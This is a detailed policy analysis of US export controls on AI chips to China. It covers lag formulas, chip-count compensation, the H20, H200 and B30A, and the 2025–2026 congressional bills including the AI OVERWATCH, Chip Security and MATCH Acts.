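Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the growth in performance per chip at about 1.6 times a year since 2015, so T is about 1.5 years. The old margin of three to four years would leave China with chips 4 to 6.3 times weaker than the best. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured only 16-bit arithmetic. If T is 2.3 years, the same margin gives a factor of 2.5 to 3.3.

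Nvidia's chips fit both rates fairly well. The B300 came out about three years after the H100 and is 2.25 times as fast when both use 8-bit numbers, close to the 2.5 that the slower rate predicts. By TPP, which also counts the B300's 4-bit arithmetic, it is about 3.4 times as strong, closer to the 4 that the faster rate predicts. Epoch AI expects little further gain from shorter number formats, so T will probably lengthen. A rule that sets the lag in years would then leave a smaller gap than it does now.

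The B300, at roughly 54,000 TPP, has 2.6 times the January 2026 ceiling, which corresponds to a lag of two years under the formula. If the ceiling never changes, the lag would grow by a year every year and reach five years by January 2029. The best American chip would then be about ten times as powerful as the best one China could buy.

### Making up the gap with more chips

A buyer with weaker chips can buy more of them to match the peak compute of a buyer with the latest chips. The table shows what this would take, relative to using the latest chips. The cost column uses the finding in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* that performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year. The power column gives a range because Epoch AI reports two rates of improvement in energy efficiency, 40 percent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is about 29 percent a year.

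| Lag | Chips | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 2.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
| 3 years | 4.0 times | 3.3 times | 2.2 to 2.7 times |
| 4 years | 6.3 times | 4.9 times | 2.8 to 3.8 times |

The amount of networking equipment needed grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. The extra power is a smaller obstacle in China than in most countries, since China has plenty of electricity.

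The penalty varies a lot by chip. Nvidia sells the B300 for its largest systems in a form called the GB300. According to Epoch AI's figures, matching the compute of GB300s costs 2.3 times as much with H200s and 7.3 times as much with H20s. The Institute for Progress found a lower premium for the H200, about 50 percent, mainly because it compared 8-bit arithmetic and used rental prices.

Peak arithmetic also understates how far older chips lag in some uses. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Newer systems have faster memory and links, which help run agents but aren't measured by TPP. A buyer that matches the latest chips only in arithmetic may therefore have less capacity to run agents.

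### Why the quantity matters

The ratio of American to Chinese compute is

(n_US / n_China) × 2^(L/T),

where n is the number of chips in each country. Suppose the United States installs 10 million of the best chips and China installs chips that are three years older, and therefore four times weaker. If China buys 1 million, the United States gets 40 times as much compute. If China buys 5 million, it gets only 8 times as much. Both outcomes comply with the same limit on each chip.

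A per-chip limit doesn't restrict the number of chips sold, which is also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Performance per chip grows by a factor of only 1.6, so the number of chips must grow by a factor of about 1.6 as well.

In 2001 and 2002, the Defense Department concluded that a cluster of weaker computers could not match a single powerful one, while the State Department thought that clustering had made export controls on computers ineffective. AI developers already train their models on thousands of linked chips, so the State Department's argument fits AI better.

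Moolenaar's cap addresses this, but its effect depends on what officials count. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. China therefore has about 14 percent as much as the United States. If the cap applies to all the compute each country has, China already exceeds it, and BIS could not approve any sales.

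If the cap applies to each year's new compute, the answer is very different. Suppose American buyers receive 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100 equivalents. Ten percent of that is 1.66 million, and Huawei's own production uses up 0.88 million, which leaves room for

1.66 − 0.88 = 0.78 million

The allowance, measured in H200s, is not far below the number of chips BIS had approved by May 2026. Counting the chips that Google, Amazon and other American companies design would raise it further.

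A relative cap also rises with American capacity. If that capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, so does the maximum China is allowed. The cap preserves the ratio between the two countries, but it does not stop China from acquiring enough compute for any particular purpose.

### The H20, H200 and B30A under each design

The rejected proposal to sell China the B30A, which has about half the B300's performance at about half its price, tested how powerful a chip the compromise could allow. In his August 2025 letter, Moolenaar objected to basing the limit on American chips, and specifically to selling China a chip "with a 50% reduction from the leading edge".

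The table applies each design to the three chips as of late 2025. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.

| Design | H20 | H200 | B30A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation behind the best American chip | Allowed | Allowed | Refused until Rubin is on sale |
| Two generations behind | Refused until Rubin is on sale | Refused until Rubin is on sale | Refused until Rubin's successor is on sale |
| No more than half the best chip's performance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
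| Just above China's best volume chip | Probably refused | Refused | Refused |
| October 2023 limits | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| January 2026 ceilings | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

The H20 is a hard case for Moolenaar's threshold. Huawei's 910C has more than five times the H20's TPP, so the H20 would easily pass on TPP alone. But its memory was better than that of any chip Chinese companies were mass-producing in 2025, so "probably refused" seems right. Huawei's 950DT, however, has memory about as fast as the H20's. If officials decide that Huawei makes enough of them, the threshold could allow the H20 from about late 2026, three years after Nvidia introduced it. The H200 would still fail because it has about twice the 950DT's TPP.

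The B30A shows why a limit on the performance of each chip can accomplish little. Halving both the performance and the price leaves the cost of compute unchanged, and the buyer simply needs twice as many chips. Using Epoch AI's 2025 prices and leaving out the tariff, $10 billion would buy the following amounts:

| Chip | H100 equivalents for $10 billion | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
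| H20 | 120,000 | 14% |
| H200 | 385,000 | 44% |
| B30A | 900,000 | 102% |

The B30A would therefore have competed hardest with Huawei on price while adding the most to China's compute. Because Huawei can sell every chip it makes, that competition would mostly have lowered Huawei's prices. The H20 adds much less training compute but can take a good deal of inference work from Ascend. Under Moolenaar's threshold, American sales would have had little effect on Huawei's market in 2025, because Washington would have allowed only chips close to what Chinese companies could already make, and his cap would have limited how many could be sold.

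A limit on performance per dollar would deal with the B30A better, but officials would have to regulate prices as well as chips. A cap on total TPP sold would be simpler, because two half-strength chips would count the same as one full-strength chip.

### The best case for the compromise

The H20's sales before the ban show that a chip can be far from the frontier and still keep customers. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $18.5 billion on H20s between the start of 2024 and September 2025, nearly all of it in China. The H20 offered only a third as much peak compute per dollar as the H100, but its fast memory and support for CUDA evidently made up for much of the difference.

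A chip that improves on a known schedule could extend this relationship. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that changing platforms causes costly delays, so developers who have moved may not want to move back. It presents strong Chinese demand for the H200 as a chance to keep developers on Nvidia's platform, and notes that the chip is already a generation behind Blackwell. Some people in China fear the same outcome. In ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, the commentator Wu Zihao warns that renewed sales would hurt Chinese chips in the long run and that dependence on Nvidia's ecosystem "may prove impossible to reverse".

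A published formula would also make policy more predictable. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to leave Nvidia, each sudden reversal raised the expected risk of another cutoff. That risk would gradually fall if several administrations followed the formula. The formula would also let Nvidia respond as Huawei improves, whereas a fixed limit gives Huawei every customer who wants a stronger chip than the limit allows.

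The most defensible version combines a moving limit on each chip with a firm limit on total compute. The Carnegie Endowment similarly wrote that the effects of H200 sales would be "far less dramatic" if the administration limited the numbers and used each shipment as leverage. The combined limits don't require agreement on whether the H200 is a generation or eighteen months behind, but they do require a reliable count of China's compute, which is hard to get because of smuggling.

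### Objections from both sides

Supporters of denial object that a fixed lag would have Washington arming a rival on a schedule. With a three-year lag, China would get in 2029 the chips that trained today's best American models, and its developers could plan for them. In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if the United States has to sell H200s, it should limit the number and not give away future chips "on a similar delay". The objection is strong against a lag with no cap on the number of chips sold. A cap weakens it for people who care about America's relative position, but not for those who fear a specific capability, such as an automated hacker, because China would still reach it later.

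Rhodium Group points out another problem with measuring from Chinese chips. If Washington relaxes its limits whenever those chips improve, Beijing gains twice from supporting Huawei, because it gets better domestic chips and then access to better American ones. A lag measured from the American frontier avoids this incentive, but it doesn't account for whether the permitted chip is better than anything China has.

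Supporters of dependence worry that the chips will be too weak to keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei. This criticism applies most to Moolenaar's threshold, which is designed so that a developer would lose almost no performance by switching. Only the cost of rewriting software would discourage the move, and AI tools are already reducing that cost. The high prices that sellers can ask for smuggled Blackwell servers show that Chinese buyers want something better.

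A better chip may not solve the problem either. In Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, a commentator named Xiang predicted that China would respond coldly to the H200 and perhaps allow only a tiny amount of imports, because Washington could approve sales one day and ban them the next. He was roughly right about the imports. His claim that China had not needed the H20 is hard to reconcile with $18.5 billion in sales. But his point about distrust applies to any chip whose supply depends on yearly decisions in Washington.

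A stronger chip would answer the second group but give the first group more reason to object. Selling a small number of strong chips would ease the conflict somewhat, since the total could stay low while each buyer got something it valued. Beijing's rationing of the H200 already has nearly this effect, but it creates little dependence because it leaves most of the inference market to Huawei.

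## Congress against the sales

The executive branch decides how far behind the frontier the chips sold to China must be, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves the technical limits to the Commerce Department. President Trump was therefore able to stop sales of the H20, allow them again and open the way for the H200 without a vote in Congress. Since 2025, members of both parties have introduced at least six bills to take away some of that discretion. Three of them are now due to go into the annual defense bill. They would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 open to licensing.

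| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main effect | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Senators Banks (R) and Warren (D) | American buyers get chips before Chinese ones | Passed the Senate in October 2025, dropped in December |
| SAFE Chips Act | Senators Ricketts (R) and Coons (D) | No chips stronger than those China could buy in late 2025, for 30 months | Introduced in December 2025 |
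| Remote Access Security Act | Representative Lawler (R) | BIS can require licenses for rented computing power | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Senator Cotton (R), Representative Huizenga (R) | Exported chips carry a means of checking their location | Due to go into the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Senator Ricketts (R) | Allies restrict chipmaking machines, or the United States does it for them | Due to go into the defense bill |
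| AI OVERWATCH Act | Representative Mast (R), Senator Banks (R) | Ban on the strongest chips, notice to Congress for others | Due to go into the defense bill |

### Why 2025 ended without a law

The GAIN AI Act would bar companies from exporting advanced chips to China while American customers were waiting for them. The Senate passed it on October 9, 2025, as part of its defense bill, by 77 votes to 20. A supporter called it "simply an American first amendment" in a statement quoted in Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*.

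This proposal might have blocked most sales of good chips to China, though it sounds milder than denial because a company could still sell China any chip that Americans did not want. American AI companies were buying nearly all the good chips they could get, and an H200 uses memory that could go into a Blackwell. The H20 could probably still have been sold to China, since hardly anyone elsewhere wanted it.

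GAIN was not in the House defense bill, so negotiators for the two chambers could drop it without a separate vote. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* lists Microsoft, a large buyer of chips, as a supporter, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association as opponents. The White House sided with Nvidia. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat GAIN.

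Congressional leaders released the final text late on Sunday, December 7, without the limits on chip sales, according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Trump announced the H200 decision the next day.

In a July 2026 press release reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks's office said the administration had put GAIN's core principles into its January rule on the H200. That is largely true, since exporters must confirm that sales to China do not delay American orders. But the Commerce Department judges whether exporters meet that condition, and it approved nearly 880,000 chips in the rule's first four months.

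Ricketts and Coons introduced a stricter bill, the SAFE Chips Act, on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump's announcement. It would have required the Commerce Department to deny licenses for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy, including the H200. The bill is not among the three now attached to the defense bill.

### Location checks, rentals and machines

Cotton's Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring a location-tracking mechanism on advanced chips and making exporters notify the government if a chip had left its intended destination or someone had tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A version that Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defense bill starts more cautiously, by having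 the government assess which mechanisms would reliably verify a chip's location.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders in September to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. It argued that "merely creating the impression" of more American government control over the technology does harm. This objection is serious for anyone who wants the world to build on American chips. Beijing had complained about possible tracking of the H20 a year earlier. But Nvidia announced on November 30 that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits. Nvidia seems to think foreign customers will tolerate some tracking.

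The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22. BIS has long held that its export regulations do not cover cloud computing, and the bill would let it license remote use directly. In FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress in June to add the measure to the defense bill. BIS's November rule has since dealt with large rentals indirectly, by restricting the supply of chips to data centers. A law would still be harder to undo, because a later administration can repeal a rule without Congress.

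The MATCH Act would require the Commerce and State Departments to press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese chipmakers. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls. If they did not, American controls would apply to their companies' machines. The bill would most affect ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, and the Dutch government has objected to the bill. Negotiators have softened it by replacing an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

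Supporters of chip sales have less reason to oppose the MATCH Act than the other bills, because buyers who cannot make good chips at home stay dependent longer. But the industry council opposed it too.

### Treating chips like weapons

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act less than two weeks after the H200 announcement. It covered every data center chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Before approving a sale to China or another listed adversary, the administration would have to notify Congress, which would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. FDD Action compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

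The arms-sale process gives Congress less power than it seems to. A joint resolution goes to the president, who would be asked to block a sale that his own administration wanted. To override a veto, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. All of this would have to happen within the 30 days. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions against weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

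The notice may matter more than the veto. The public first saw the list of approved H200 sales when Mast released the records in November 2026, more than six months after the latest approvals on it. Under his bill, Congress would have known about each sale a month before it was final. Members could have questioned officials or threatened other legislation while the Commerce Department could still change its decision.

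On January 21, 2026, the committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr voted no. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the committee had added a two-year ban on sales of Blackwell chips to China. The ban helped win Democratic votes, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove. The committee also voted 47 to 0 for a report on China's AI capabilities, Roll Call noted.

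### What the Senate text would require

Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30, cosponsored by Republicans Cotton and Ricketts and Democrats Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data center chips into two classes.

"Restricted" chips have a TPP of 21,000 or more, or very high performance for their silicon area. BIS would have to deny all license applications for them indefinitely. The bill would also restrict chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 if they have a TPP of 4,800 or more, with lower limits for chips with higher performance for their silicon area. Nvidia therefore could not sell China a new chip designed to fall just below the 21,000 limit.

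"Covered" chips form a larger class, which starts at a TPP of 4,800 or at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s. The H200 is covered on both counts. The H20 has a TPP of only

296 × 8 = 2,368,

but its memory is fast enough to bring it in. Companies would need an individual license to sell covered chips to China, and BIS would have to send each application to Congress 30 days before approving it. Because the rules for new restricted chips do not mention memory, Nvidia could probably still seek a license for a successor to the H20 with weak arithmetic and very fast memory.

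The Commerce Department would have to certify several things about each sale, and two of these certifications could amount to a ban. One is that approval would not harm the American advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. Read literally, this rules out nearly every sale, since any chip that China gains narrows the ratio. Officials who wanted to sell could reply that the United States would keep an advantage, though a smaller one. By the earlier calculation, even if China bought 600,000 H200s, Nvidia would make 15 units of compute for everyone else for each new unit in China.

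The other demanding certification would require the government to state that it has no information indicating that the buyer has ever supported, even indirectly, its country's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities. That would be difficult to certify for approved buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, such as Tencent and Alibaba. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, so the certification would not have identified all of them before approval.

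The April text would also cancel all existing licenses for covered chips. New ones would have to wait until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress a national AI strategy. The bill sets no deadline for that strategy. If officials had it ready on the day the bill became law, the first new license could follow after about

14 + 30 = 44 days.

If officials took a year to write the required paperwork, China would get no licensed chips for more than a year. But an administration that wanted to sell sooner could finish the paperwork faster, so the ban would mostly restrict one that does not mind the delay.

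In the strategy, officials would have to determine whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. The claim that it would is an important part of the case for sales. No earlier law or rule had made the government decide whether that claim was true before approving sales.

The bill excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Chinese internet companies have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. How Nvidia advertises those cards could partly determine whether they would need a license.

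The April text would loosen the rules for friendly countries. American companies that meet security standards could send covered chips to most of the world without the usual license if they kept ownership and control of them. More than half of a company's computing power would have to stay in the United States. This resembles the administration's policy of spreading the American technology stack among allies, and supporters used it to argue that the bill did not reject Trump's plan.

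### The case against the bills

Opponents of OVERWATCH repeated the main arguments for dependence, that the chips on offer were not the best and that sales kept Beijing reliant on American technology. In June, the Washington Examiner opinion article *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* accepted that some guardrails were necessary but called broad limits on chip exports the wrong way to secure American leadership.

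David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, and the activist Laura Loomer also opposed the bill. Many of Trump's supporters objected that it undermined the president's authority. Warren Davidson, a Republican on the committee, replied that lobbyists and influencers had spread "immense amounts of lies and half-truths", and that the bill carried out Trump's own plan.

The objection about authority deserved more attention. A president who can offer or withhold chips can bargain with them, as Trump did when he exchanged the H20 for rare earth magnets, and a fixed ban takes that option away. But if a law forbids a sale, other governments have more reason to believe a president who says he cannot make it.

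Nvidia has also played down the size of the trade. It said the H200 licenses had generated little interest, which is hard to reconcile with applications to sell more than 3.4 million chips. It also said H200 sales in China were less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. Low sales weaken the case for an urgent law, but they also mean a law would cost Nvidia little.

Beijing also objected in July to the plan to add three of the bills to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

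### From the July draft to the hearing

By mid-July 2026 the bills had a route into law. The Senate's managers planned to put OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH into a manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders agree on in advance. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Cotton's chip security bill in it.

Banks's OVERWATCH had become milder by then. According to his office, the July version would ban the strongest chips for 18 months instead of indefinitely. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sales would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on users or give unauthorized parties remote access. These conditions closely follow the January rule. The office's summary mentions neither the certification about America's computing advantage nor the cancellation of existing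 licenses.

The defense bill then stalled until after the November elections. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In September, Senate Democrats used Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to press for votes on the chip bills.

The Megaspeed affair put more pressure on Congress. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, of diverting chips to China. On November 12, Huang resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom some accounts described as a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

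The main issue for chip policy is how far the government can rely on Nvidia to check its customers. Under the January rule, an exporter has to vouch for a buyer's screening and security. If Nvidia, the largest exporter, misjudged a major customer, it could also misjudge the buyers of H200s.

On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to buyers it thought were diverting, or would divert, chips to China. This covers only what Nvidia believed and leaves open whether diversion took place. He said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed she was an intelligence agent. He promised to investigate, and described a new chief compliance officer, a vice president for global intelligence and a board committee on export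 controls.

Huang also said he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This concession was useful to supporters of the Chip Security Act because Huang was accepting that the government has a role in finding diverted chips. Banks asked why Huang now said he supported legislation that Nvidia had spent millions to defeat. Huang answered that he did not recall the comment.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said the main questions were how Huang had raised profits by endangering national security and why the government had let him. She and other lawmakers accused him of lying about the sales, but the hearing did not settle the allegation.

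The affair probably did more to speed up the bills than to create support for them. They were in the Senate's plans four months before Huang resigned, but Scott, whose committee is responsible for export controls, had not backed them. By late November, Republicans were joining Democrats in calling for tighter rules, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Scott signaled his support for the first time on December 3.

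The remedy only partly addresses the Megaspeed scandal. American rules already barred sales of Blackwells to China, and the company is suspected of evading such rules, not of using a license. Location checks might therefore have stopped it, but a ban on licensed sales would not have.

### The package of December 2026

Scott endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. OVERWATCH now also contains remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. The text is a compromise between several versions.

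| Version of OVERWATCH | Blackwell-class chips | H200 | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | Two-year ban | License | 30 days to block a sale |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Ban without an end date | License after demanding certifications | 30 days' notice |
| Mast's amendment to the House defense bill, June 2026 | Ban without an end date | License after demanding certifications | 30 days to block a sale |
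| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | 18-month ban | License after milder certifications | Receives the certifications |
| Negotiated package, as reported in December | Ban of at least 18 months | Case-by-case license | 30 days to block a sale |

Mast's June proposal, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), matches the Senate's April text almost word for word, apart from the joint resolution. The December package appears to take the length of the ban from the Senate and the 30-day window from the House. Its final wording will determine whether Congress can block a sale only by a joint resolution and whether existing H200 licenses survive. On December 5, Banks still described the Senate as about to pass the measures.

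Trump has not made his position on the package clear. The White House opposed GAIN in 2025 and OVERWATCH in January 2026, although Mast said the administration had given technical help with one of the changes. In September a White House spokesman did not address the bills but praised Trump's export controls as "the most rigorous" in modern history. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said the proper restrictions were already in place. Banks, who needs Republican votes, presents the bill as putting Trump's policy into law.

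A veto would be hard to justify because the defense bill covers much more than chips, and Congress has passed one every year for over half a century. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

### Public opinion

A Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on the day of the hearing found that 64 percent of Americans wanted chip trade policy to prioritize keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. Fifty-seven percent favored strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

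Banks told a forum at the Reagan Library that over 60 percent opposed sending China the "highest-end chips". The figure for that question was 57 percent, and he seems to have been thinking of the figure for the other question.

In June the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 64 percent of 1,023 likely voters would restrict chip sales when national security required it, and 25 percent would maximize exports. The institute advocates stricter AI policy, but the later Reagan survey had a similar result, which suggests that the institute's sponsorship did not distort the answer much.

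The polls are good evidence that a Blackwell ban is popular, but weak evidence of opposition to selling the H200. Both present security and exports as competing goals, whereas the dependence strategy holds that exports improve security. Someone who agrees with Huang could therefore choose security and still favor selling the H200. The question about the most advanced chips applies to Blackwell, which the Trump administration already refuses to sell.

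Americans also do not reject trade with China in general. In a May 2026 YouGov survey for American Compass (2026), a group that opposes the chip sales, 59 percent rated the opening of markets with China over the past 25 years as mostly positive.

### Denial, or a limit on the president

On chips, the package mainly limits what the president may do. Blackwell already faces a presumption of denial, but the administration can lift that by itself, as it did for the H200. Huang has said he would comply if the government wanted a quarter of Blackwell sales to China. The bill would temporarily bar the administration from approving those sales. If it becomes law at the end of December 2026 and the ban lasts exactly 18 months, Trump would regain the power to approve them at the end of June 2028, almost seven months before his term ends.

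By then the B300 would be about three years old, and the best American chip might be four times as powerful if chips improve at the faster rate given in the previous section. Selling the B300 then would be an ordinary use of the old sliding scale. A temporary ban can therefore work as a delay, and supporters of denial would have to win another vote to block the sales for longer.

Congress has left the decision on H200 sales with the Commerce Department and given itself a month to object. If it were committed to denial, it would have chosen the SAFE Chips Act, or at least kept the certifications in the April text. Its objections will probably fail if the president insists on a sale. They could still harm the dependence strategy, because a Chinese company would have to consider a possible vote in Congress, as well as the changing policies of two governments, before it relied on American chips.

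The MATCH Act is much closer to real denial. The memory shortage that limits Huawei could ease as Chinese factories expand, but they need foreign machines to expand. If allies go along, the act could reduce China's computing power in 2030 by more than a ban on Blackwell sales until 2028 would. It would also keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips for longer, whether or not Washington chose to sell them any.
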